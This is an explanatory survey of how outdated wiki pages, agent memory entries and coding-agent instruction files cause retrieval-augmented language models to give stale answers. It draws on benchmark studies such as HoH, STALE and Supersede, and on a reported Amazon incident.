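Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model a current document. Software searches a collection for text related to a question and adds the results to the prompt. For a correct answer, the search has to return the current page and the model has to use it. Either step can fail if the collection still contains older versions of the page.

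### How a search can rank an old page above its correction

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question when it arrives. The software then compares the two vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| × |**p**|)

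Here **q** is the question's vector and **p** is the passage's. The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software puts the highest-scoring passages, often five to twelve, into the prompt, and the language model uses them to write an answer. An older method, BM25, compares words instead of vectors. A passage gets points for each word it shares with the question, with more points for rare words and fewer if the passage is long.

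Neither score takes dates into account. Suppose the furniture maker's wiki has a page titled "Spending limit for orders without approval", which gives the old figure of 5,000 euros. The finance director's correction reads "It's 2,000 from now on." If the purchasing agent searches for the phrase in the title, the old page matches every word and the correction matches almost none. If the director had copied the page and changed only the figure, both versions would get nearly the same score, and small differences in wording would decide which ranked higher. Splitting a document can also separate a rule from the date at the top of its page.

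Contradictory search results are common. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (2026) collected 1,814 real questions with about ten web passages each, and 57.2% of the questions had passages that explicitly contradicted each other. Outdated passages are only one possible cause.

### When a document contradicts trained knowledge

A knowledge conflict can be between a document and the model's trained knowledge, or between two documents. An agent should nearly always follow a current document that contradicts its trained knowledge. When two documents disagree, the agent has to work out which one is current.

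In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues ran an early test of how models handle passages that contradict their training. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind, such as a different person's name. A model that followed the passage would give the new name, but the models of that time often gave the original one, which they had learned in training.

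In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) conclude from research published in 2024 that more recent models usually follow a clear document if nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. They add that when the prompt contains evidence for both the document's answer and the one learned in training, models tend to give the learned answer, and larger models do so more.

The prompt also affects whether a model accepts a surprising document. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* tested Qwen2.5-7B on 74 invented facts that contradict common knowledge, such as that the official language of Japan is Swedish. When the prompt told the model to rely only on the supplied statements, it gave the invented answer to all 74 questions if nothing contradicted it. With an earlier prompt that encouraged it to answer "unknown" when in doubt, and only the invented fact to read, it gave the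 invented answer to 28 questions and "unknown" to the other 46. An instruction to trust the supplied documents therefore makes a model more likely to accept a genuine update, but presumably also a stale page.

Researchers disagree about whether facts that change over time are easier to update by giving the model new text. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) revisits two earlier studies with opposite results. In DynamicQA, Wikipedia passages were less likely to change a model's answer about a changing fact than about a fixed one. In MULAN, changing facts were easier to update. DynamicQA used the number of Wikipedia edits to estimate which facts change, so many of the facts it classed as changing had stayed the same. Both studies tested only models with about 7 billion parameters.

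*Task Matters* (2026) found that conflicts between a document and a model's trained knowledge hurt performance more on tasks that rely more on that knowledge. Techniques that made models follow the document more closely, such as repeating it, helped when the document contained everything the models needed but hurt when they also needed trained knowledge. The purchasing agent often needs both, as when it has to learn from a document where to buy solvents and already know that paint thinner is a solvent.

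### How HoH pairs outdated pages with current ones

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a collection contains both an old page and its replacement. The researchers built its 96,124 questions from monthly copies of Wikipedia between June and November 2024.

A program found 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed from one month to the next. Simple rules removed about three-quarters of them, including spelling corrections. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 pairs that people had labelled, then removed 86% of the rest, which it judged to contain no factual change. It was right in 96.8% of test cases. For each remaining pair, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a question with an old and a new answer, and the system discarded questions that repeatedly failed a quality check. For example, the answer to a question about the current Master of the Horse was Lord de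 Mauley in the June copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. If a fact changed again later, the previous answer stayed in the dataset, labelled as outdated.

Ouyang and colleagues also built a search engine containing 219,463 documents, made up of current and earlier versions of the articles. With BM25 alone, the top five results included a current document for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. When the engine also lowered the scores of older documents, the share of questions with an outdated document fell to 49.5%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70.2%.

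Stronger filtering by date made this trade-off worse. In the standard set-up, an embedding model searched passages from the engine's top 20 documents. Its first five results included a current passage for 73.1% of questions and an outdated one for 55.1%. MRAG, an existing method that takes time into account, cut the outdated share to 5.7% but also cut the current share to 31.8%.

These results partly depend on how the HoH collection was made. Its outdated pages are earlier versions of the same articles, so they are nearly identical to the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues point out that outdated pages on the web come from many sources and differ much more. A company wiki that keeps old copies of its policies would resemble HoH more than the web does.

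### Answers with current, outdated, both or no passages

The next experiment left out the search and controlled what three open models read. Each prompt included today's date, the date each document was last modified, and instructions to use the most up-to-date information and to reply "Unsure" if not sure. The table covers prompts with three passages and prompts with none. A distracting passage resembles the question but does not contain the answer. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the share of wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model was unsure.

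| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and two distracting | 93% / 4% | 89% / 5% | 77% / 4% |
| Current, outdated and one distracting | 81% / 14% | 67% / 19% | 54% / 20% |
| Outdated and two distracting | 14% / 81% | 12% / 77% | 8% / 69% |
| None | 9% / 29% | 4% / 15% | 1% / 2% |

Ouyang and colleagues found that replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points and made wrong answers three to five times as common. GPT-4o, tested on 1,000 questions, fell from 92.8% to 78.4%, a drop similar to Llama-3.1-70B's. Adding more distracting passages had a much smaller effect. When the prompt contained a current passage and no outdated one, going from two distracting passages to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by less than half a point.

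All three models did worst when they had an outdated passage and no current one, giving a wrong answer in 69 to 81% of cases. Without any passages, they mostly replied that they were unsure. An agent that can ask a person is therefore worse off finding only the old policy than finding nothing.

This result is weak evidence of how well the models reason, because nothing in the prompt showed that the answer had changed. Some outdated pages were only a month older than their replacements. A careful person could easily have made the same mistake, though they might have added "as of June", which the required short answer discouraged. To avoid such errors, the system has to find the newer page or check the fact elsewhere. When the prompt contained both versions with their dates, the models had the information they needed but still often chose the old answer.

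Ouyang and colleagues call every wrong answer "harmful" if the model did not say it was unsure, but some of these errors would matter very little. One of the questions, for example, is after which match Wikipedia last updated the statistics of Jamaica's football team.

### The order of the passages

In HoH, the best place to put the newest document depended on the model. With one current, one outdated and one distracting passage, Llama-3.1-70B answered 88.4% of questions correctly when the newest came first and 73.5% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the newest last, scoring 63.9% compared with 41.4% when it came first. The order made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored 78.8% with the newest first and 80.3% with it last. A company that switches models may therefore have to change how it sorts documents.

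Ouyang and colleagues also showed each model both versions of a document and one answer, and asked whether that answer was the most current. Qwen2.5-7B rejected outdated answers only 41.3% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 58.5%. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.2% of the original questions correctly when it accepted the current answer and rejected the outdated one, but only 24.7% when it got both judgements wrong.

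In the cases where Llama-3.1-70B rejected both the outdated and the current answer, it then answered 35.9% of the original questions incorrectly. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can recognise information as outdated and use it anyway. A simpler explanation is that the model could not tell the two versions apart, since it had also rejected the current answer.

### Questions about earlier years

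The newest value is the wrong answer when someone asks about the past, such as an auditor asking the purchasing agent what its spending limit was in March. Özer and Yıldız tested models on such questions using Temporal Wiki, which includes questions like which team LeBron James played for in 2014. They gave the models Wikipedia pages without tables or bullet-point lists, so the models had to find the answer in ordinary text.

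Llama-3.1-70B answered 62% of the questions correctly without any documents. The table shows how many of these questions, and how many of the ones it got wrong, it answered correctly when given documents.

| What the model read | Questions it had got right | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page from soon after the year in question | 83% | 65% |
| Whole page, latest version | 76% | 62% |
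| Twelve passages from the page of that time | 92% | 78% |
| Twelve passages from the latest version | 90% | 77% |
| A table of dated facts | 90% | 81% |

Reading the latest version of the whole page made the model miss 24% of the questions it could already answer. It still gained more correct answers than it lost, and its overall accuracy works out to about 71%. With twelve passages from the same page instead, accuracy is about 85%. Retrieval therefore helped on balance, partly because it left out much of the page.

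The last row shows a method that Özer and Yıldız call knowledge organization. The model identifies the subject and relation in the question, such as LeBron James and his teams. It then collects the dated facts about that subject from the documents and answers using only the entries that match. For Llama-3.1-70B, the method did not beat ordinary retrieval on questions the model could already answer, but the two smaller models did better with it on both groups of questions.

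The advantage was larger when a question asked for every answer over time, such as all the teams a player had belonged to. In this test, Unified Clark, the models read a collection of dated news articles. Llama-3.1-70B scored 43% with all the articles in the prompt, 68% with retrieved passages and 76% with the table of facts. GPT-4o mini scored 47%, 48% and 69% respectively. An agent that deleted old values could not answer such questions, so agents need to keep those values with their dates.

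### Answers that do not mention the disagreement

A model that can't tell which document is current can at least report that the documents disagree. Kurfali (2026) uses the term "conflict blindness" for an answer that follows one part of the evidence without mentioning another part that contradicts it. Such an answer is not a hallucination, because some of the text supports it. The error is hard to catch because someone who checks the cited page will find the answer there.

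In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) hid three contradictory statements in a long Wikipedia text, such as three invented names for the capital of an invented country. None of the statements was correct or more recent than the others, so a good reply would have pointed out the contradiction. On average, ten models gave a single answer in 82.6% of cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, tested on only 50 texts, consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose.

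The models tended to choose whichever answer appeared most often. In the baseline layout, mentioning an answer five times instead of once multiplied its odds of selection by about 63 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 2.3 in Llama-3.3-70B. Kurfalı and Östling found no general preference for the statement that came last. Repetition could favour outdated rules, because an old rule has had time to spread into manuals, emails and notes, while its correction may exist only once. For example, the purchasing agent's old limit is in an instruction file, the agent's own notes and the wiki, but the new limit is in a single message.

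Newer models can fail this way too. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) put two contradictory statements into a collection of news articles, such as two different names for a company's chief executive. When the articles totaled about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave one answer without mentioning the other in all 2,400 cases. At about 25,000 words, it did so in 2,385.

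The test was hard for GPT-5.2 because the prompt asked for only the full name and the model ran at its lowest reasoning setting. When Östling and Kurfalı repeated part of the experiment without asking for only a name, models reported more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority. Asking directly works better. Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when told to look for them. Software that has to handle conflicting documents should therefore ask the model to report conflicts and leave room for them in the answer. For example, the purchasing agent can't report two spending limits if the form has only one field for the limit.

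### Replacing an unrelated fact with an obsolete one

The studies so far don't show whether an outdated statement does more damage than any other additional text. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* tests this with FactConsolidation, a task from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025). The model receives a numbered list of facts and a rule that when two facts conflict, the one with the higher number replaces the other. For example, an early fact names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The correct answer is Kyd, although the real author is Beaumarchais.

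According to *MoM* (2026), the shortest list has 455 facts about 239 separate matters, and later entries overwrite the facts on 131 of them. Published systems do surprisingly badly on this task, given that the rule is simply that later entries replace earlier ones. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (2026) reports scores of 54% for the retrieval system HippoRAG-v2, 48% for BM25 and 18% for the memory system Mem0. On questions that require combining several facts, none of 22 systems scored above 7%.

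*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 questions about a set of 455 facts, varying how many tokens of retrieved text the model received. The model often gave an answer that differed from the newest statement, but the search did not cause these errors, because BM25 found that statement for every question. For 74 of the questions, the search also returned an obsolete statement.

| Retrieved text | Average number of statements | All questions | Questions with an obsolete statement | Other questions |
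|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The smallest amount of text already included the obsolete statement for all 74 questions, so the larger amounts did not introduce the conflict, but they seem to have made it harder to resolve. Accuracy also fell on a list of 2,310 facts, from 69% with 64 tokens to 58% with 512. Retrieving more text as a precaution can therefore lower accuracy even when the text is certain to include the current fact.

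The next test kept the amount of text the same. For each of the 74 questions, one prompt contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Adding the obsolete statement reduced accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 of the resulting errors, the model gave the obsolete value.

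This is good evidence that the obsolete statement caused the errors, since nothing else in the prompt had changed. It doesn't show that the statement caused errors because it was obsolete. The unrelated statements shared no significant words with the question, so only one statement in the first prompt could answer it. A false statement that was never current might have caused just as many errors.

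A program can apply the numbering rule without relying on the model's judgement. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) cites a gain of 10.8 points from having software select the statement with the highest number. This remedy depends on every statement having a reliable version number.

### Whether trained knowledge favours the old value

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* raises an objection to its own result. The obsolete statements in FactConsolidation often agree with common knowledge, while the newer ones contradict it. When a model answers that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, it may have chosen that statement because it is older, because it is true, or both. Without any statements to read, Qwen2.5-7B answered none of the 74 questions as the benchmark required.

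Trained knowledge alone can't explain this, because the model accepted all 74 invented facts when the obsolete statement was absent. The effect may require both trained knowledge and the old statement. HoH allows a rough comparison because it tested the same model on questions where trained knowledge played little part. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B was unsure about 97% of those questions. Adding an outdated passage still lowered its accuracy by 23 points, compared with 55 points in FactConsolidation.

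Old documents can therefore mislead a model even when its trained knowledge doesn't support them, as one would expect if attention drifts to old values. Trained knowledge may explain some of the larger drop in FactConsolidation, but the tests differ in other ways. For example, HoH labels its documents with dates, while FactConsolidation uses only numbers. To separate the two causes, the researchers suggest making the true statement the newer one or using unfamiliar names.

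The risk for the purchasing agent may therefore vary with the kind of fact. Its model can't have learned the furniture maker's spending limit during training, so the old figure can come only from old documents. But the name of a large supplier's former chief executive may appear in both the model's training data and an old wiki page.

### An outage at Amazon

In 2026, Amazon confirmed that outdated documentation had contributed to an incident affecting its shopping website or app. An engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said it had since updated its internal guidance.

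In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (*Fortune*, 12 March), Roytburg (2026) reported that Amazon's website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. Citing the *Financial Times*, Roytburg wrote that an internal document had at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed this passage before a meeting about them. Amazon disputes that AI played a part in a series of incidents, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

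Amazon also calls the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", and says its systems allowed a user's error to have more impact than it should have. This is partly fair, since the wiki was already out of date and an engineer decided to follow the advice. But the tool turned an old page into advice that the engineer was willing to act on. It is unclear from either account whether the wiki also had a current page. The search may have missed a current page, the model may have read both versions and chosen the old one, or perhaps nobody had written down the change.

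## Long-term memory that is not revised

People wrote the outdated wiki page behind the Amazon incident, but the notes an agent saves in its own workspace can also become outdated. Suppose the purchasing agent noted in February that timber goes to the Rotterdam warehouse, then learns in June that the company has given up that warehouse. Whether the agent still sends timber there in July depends on how the software writes, stores, searches and condenses the agent's long-term memory.

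### Where an old entry can survive

In a typical memory system, a model reads each conversation and extracts short statements worth keeping. The software searches the store for similar entries, and a model decides whether to add the new statement, change an old entry or delete one. An outdated entry stays in the store if the search misses it or the model doesn't detect the conflict. It also stays if nobody tells the agent about the change, a failure that *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) calls "trigger blindness" because only new observations trigger an update.

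Recognising that two statements concern the same fact can be difficult, especially when they use different names for the same person or thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. In one common method, a new statement overwrites the most similar stored one if their similarity exceeds a threshold. With this method, a later search ranked the current value first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used full names, but for only 51.3% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching the short forms against a list of full names before storing the statements raised this to 71.4%.

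Overwriting destroys the history, so some systems, such as Zep, keep the old entry and mark it as no longer valid. This helps only if the search uses that mark. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory library that works this way, on 150 facts. It correctly invalidated old entries in 157 of 179 updates, but its default search did not use these marks and put the current value first for only 34.7% of questions. Ranking valid entries first raised the share to 83.3%.

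A system that keeps everything and searches by similarity has the same problem as the company wiki. In StaleBench, this kind of search ranked an outdated value first for 53.0% of questions. Sorting the top two results by date cut this to 4.9%, but the old statements were still among the five results given to the model. With the sorting, one model, qwen2.5:14b, answered 32.9% of the questions correctly, down from 55.8% without it. Showing the year next to each statement raised its accuracy to 95.7%. The StaleBench statements were single sentences, though, and the models in HoH often gave the old answer from longer passages even with dates.

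### What condensing does to old entries

An agent's memory grows, so the software condenses it from time to time. If a summary keeps the Rotterdam address but drops the later news, the agent can't look back to check. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that the summary is then the only history available to the agent and to later summaries.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what summaries leave out. In tasks where agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, the first summary dropped on average about one of the three rules against cheating. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The study did not look for stale rules, but an instruction like "stop delivering to Rotterdam"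 resembles the kind that summaries dropped most often.

Condensing can also create new entries from old ones. The survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes Generative Agents, a system that periodically combines its notes into more general reflections and stores those too. If the purchasing agent concluded from several notes that the company prefers deliveries by sea, that conclusion could remain after someone corrected the notes.

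Repeated rewriting does further damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 kept notes on how to solve visual puzzles. It solved 43.2% of test puzzles when it rewrote its notes in place, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records instead. The notes contained lessons about puzzles, so the result doesn't show how often a rewrite preserves an outdated fact, but it strengthens the case for keeping the original messages.

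### Testing updates that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether assistants notice implicit updates about their users. In the main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they ask how to recover from a leg broken while playing basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes.

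In each scenario, the new message, combined with general knowledge, must make an earlier belief about the user false, and no message since the earlier one may deny that belief, correct it or call it outdated. In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a knock-on conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when the broken leg undermines the belief about the commute.

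Language models wrote the 400 scenarios, 200 of each type, and researchers reviewed and edited them. Each pair of messages sits in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens in total, most of it unrelated to the pair. The researchers asked three separate questions about each scenario.

| Kind of question | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Does the user still commute by cycling?" | Recognising that the old information may no longer hold |
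| Assumes the old state | "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" | Rejecting the assumption or mentioning the new situation |
| Unprompted | "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" | A plan that suits someone with a broken leg |

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. In most disagreements, it had rejected a correct answer. Each cell in the table below gives the score for same-attribute conflicts, then the score for knock-on conflicts. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini.

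| System | Direct | Assumes the old state | Unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

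Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among models without a memory system, at 55.2%. On same-attribute conflicts, it scored 92% when asked directly whether the old state still held, but only 30% when the question was worded as if it did. On knock-on conflicts, the corresponding scores were 69% and 14%. If a colleague asks the purchasing agent to "book the usual truck to Rotterdam", the agent may therefore book it, even if it would have correctly said that the warehouse is gone when asked directly.

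Going along with an assumption isn't always wrong, because a user who asks for bike maintenance months after an accident may have recovered. STALE limits this problem by having someone other than the user ask these questions, at a time when the update should still apply. But some of the expected inferences are weak. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected answer is that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

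The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current ones can do.

### New evidence that changed nothing

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. The other four scored slightly below plain GPT-4o-mini with the history shortened to fit. LightMem's top 20 search results included the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, 77.5% of those that assumed the old state, and 67.8% of the unprompted ones. Even when the results included this evidence, the model failed on 56.1% of the direct questions, 99.0% of those that assumed the old state, and 78.6% of the unprompted ones.

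When an update arrived, LightMem recalled three stored entries for comparison. These included the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update. Both versions then stayed in the store, and which one ranked higher depended on the question. In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly where the user lived, the model answered Austin. When the question asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the old Seattle entry ranked first and the best Austin entry tenth, and the model gave advice about Seattle.

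### Revising old entries when new information arrives

CUPMem, a prototype from the same researchers, resolves such conflicts when it saves new information. It sorts memories into slots, such as current health or usual way of commuting. When the user reports the broken leg, the system updates the health slot and a model predicts which other slots the injury could affect. The system then collects old entries from those slots, plus a limited number from elsewhere in the store. For each entry, a model decides whether to keep it, replace it, retire it or mark the matter as unknown. "Unknown" is the right choice for the commute because the user can't cycle but hasn't mentioned another way to get to work.

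Retired entries remain in the store as history. When a question arrives, CUPMem identifies the question's assumptions and checks them against the status of the entries. A request for a bike maintenance plan depends on a retired entry, so the system rejects the assumption and answers from current entries.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions that assumed the old state. On unprompted questions, CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below the 71% and 55% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved by reading the whole history. GPT-4o-mini is a weak model, and the researchers didn't try CUPMem with a stronger one, so it is hard to tell how much of this shortfall comes from the method. CUPMem also depends on a fixed list of slots and cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem.

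An answer can rely on an old fact without stating it, which makes answers to unprompted questions hard to check. For example, a list of weekend ideas may suit Seattle without naming the city. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) found that a GPT-5.5 checker caught 88% of outdated claims in draft answers to direct questions but only 38% in answers to unprompted ones. Their system also lists what has changed about the user and tests the draft against each current value. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, the score on STALE rose from 39.5% with search alone to 73.6% with their system. On unprompted questions, it rose from 63.5% to 80.5% for same-attribute conflicts and from 49.0% to 75.5% for knock-on ones.

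Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so a system could score well by treating all old memories as unreliable. Sun and He also tested cases where nothing had changed. Their system rewrote 80% of the answers in those cases, mostly to add a question asking the user for confirmation. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the full system did not significantly improve results.

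### Updates lost from short notes

*Supersede* (Patel, June 2026) tested simpler updates but gave the agent very little room to store them. It used the 78 knowledge-update questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory in chat assistants. These questions concern facts that a user states in one session and changes in a later one, such as where someone named Rachel moved. In one condition, the model read all the relevant sessions, usually about two, and then answered. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

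| Model | All relevant sessions | Note only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Patel correctly concludes that a stronger model doesn't close the gap, though the gap shrank from 27 points for GPT-4.1 to 15 for GPT-5.4. The gap also includes plain forgetting. For example, when GPT-5.4 was wrong about Rachel, it answered that it had no information about her. In most of the errors, the note had either lost the relevant fact or kept an earlier value, and Patel doesn't count the two separately.

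On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to about 48. Allowing 24 times as much space for notes left accuracy at 28%, with four answers improving and four getting worse. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the extra space. The added sessions were unrelated to the fact in question, so the test measures how well notes work over a long history, but not what happens when the fact keeps changing.

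Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 invented conversations, rewarding it for answering with the current value. Its score on the LongMemEval questions rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 correct answers to 13. The gain came from a single training run and could partly be chance. Patel also cites a larger improvement reported by OpenAI. ChatGPT's memory succeeded in 75.1% of the company's own tests of updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024, but OpenAI hasn't released the test.

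GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the relevant sessions in view in Supersede and 15.7% on STALE, mainly because the tests ask for different things. LongMemEval's questions ask for the current value, which the user states somewhere in the conversation. Patel calls these updates implicit because users phrase them loosely, whereas Chao and colleagues class them as explicit. STALE requires the model to infer the change, and two-thirds of its questions never ask about it. Its histories also contain 50 sessions instead of about two. GPT-5.4 scored only 35% even on the STALE questions most like LongMemEval's, which ask directly about same-attribute conflicts, so the kind of question explains only part of the difference. Neither study separates the effect of a long history from that of an implied change. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of those same STALE questions correctly, so a model can overcome both difficulties.

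### When a stale entry is worse than no memory

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, studied a game in which trusting an old memory entry could be fatal. An agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of which are holes. Its memory has one entry for each square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". The researchers then turned some safe squares into holes and some holes into safe squares, so that about 14% of the entries were wrong. At every step the agent could also read a complete and correct description of the current lake.

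The table shows the share of 250 attempts per model and condition that ended in a hole. In these attempts, the changes occurred in clusters before the agent set out. In the filtered condition, the model first compared its memory with the current lake and removed entries it judged wrong.

| Model | Unfiltered memory | Filtered memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
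| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

With unfiltered memory, GPT-4o's fatal attempts lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which is consistent with the agent walking straight to a square it remembered as safe. Filtering prevented many of these deaths, but giving GPT-4o a perfect list of the wrong entries did not detectably improve the results further. The agent sometimes stepped into a hole even after the filter had removed the misleading entry and the current description showed the danger.

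Having no memory led to fewer deaths than unfiltered memory in 11 of 12 comparisons across the four models and three patterns of change. The exception was GLM-5.1 when squares changed during the walk, where 3.2% of attempts ended in death with unfiltered memory and 4.8% without memory. Filtered memory led to fewer deaths than no memory only for GPT-4o, in two of the three patterns. *TEPA* (2026) similarly reports that an agent whose memory never revoked old entries did worse than one without memory once all the facts had reversed.

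The lake is an unusually bad case for memory because the agent can already see everything it needs, so a memory entry can't help and, if wrong, can mislead. Sun and Zhang also ran a small trial, with 30 attempts per condition, that replaced the text with a picture of the lake. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 had trouble using the picture to spot outdated entries, yet in eight of nine comparisons they reached the goal more often with the old memory than with none. Most of the old entries were still correct, which apparently made them more useful to these models than the picture.

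## Instruction files that no longer match the code

A coding agent receives its instruction file as orders, although many lines in it only describe how the project looked when someone wrote them. If a team moves its code from `print` to a logging library but leaves the line "Use print() for progress messages" in the file, the agent is told to use `print()` while working in a project full of examples that use the logging library.

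### How agents load instruction files

The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex CLI (OpenAI) each combine a personal instruction file, which applies to all of a user's projects, with the current project's instruction files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code puts the text of these files in a user message after the system prompt, with the personal file first, and Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. In Codex, files closer to the working directory override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

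After compacting a conversation, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but it may lose instructions that the user gave only in the chat. For example, if the file is out of date and the user corrected it by writing "we use logging now" in the chat, Claude Code may be left with only the file's outdated instruction.

Projects that support several agents often keep more than one instruction file, and the files can become inconsistent. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. In Dawarich, an open-source app for location history, AGENTS.md gives a command for checking JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if the project has no CLAUDE.md,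 so Claude Code would use Biome, while Codex would use Prettier. Some of these differences may be deliberate.

### Why the files age

Compilers and tests quickly expose many mismatches within code, but people have to update documentation by hand, as *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) points out. Much of an instruction file depends on the code staying the same. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that in popular open-source projects, on average, 52.6% of the statements in these files are rules and 29.8% are descriptions. The rest are references, such as commands and pointers to other files.

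Estimates of how often people update the files differ widely. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 441 company repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). In the 217 that had AI configuration files, developers had never modified 73.8% of those files after first committing them. The history ended in February 2026, so some files had had little time to change. In Zarzycki's census, 81.8% of projects had changed their instructions since creating them, and *Agent READMEs* (2025) also describes open-source files as actively maintained. The company figure counts every file separately, including reusable commands and definitions of individual agents, whereas Zarzycki treats a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analysed.

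Even frequent edits don't keep a file current if they mostly add text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. The longer an instruction had survived, the less likely anyone was to delete it, even though the oldest instructions have had the most time to go stale and most need checking. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and can't tell whether removing it is safe. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason, although Zarzycki's broader count found one in about a quarter of directives.

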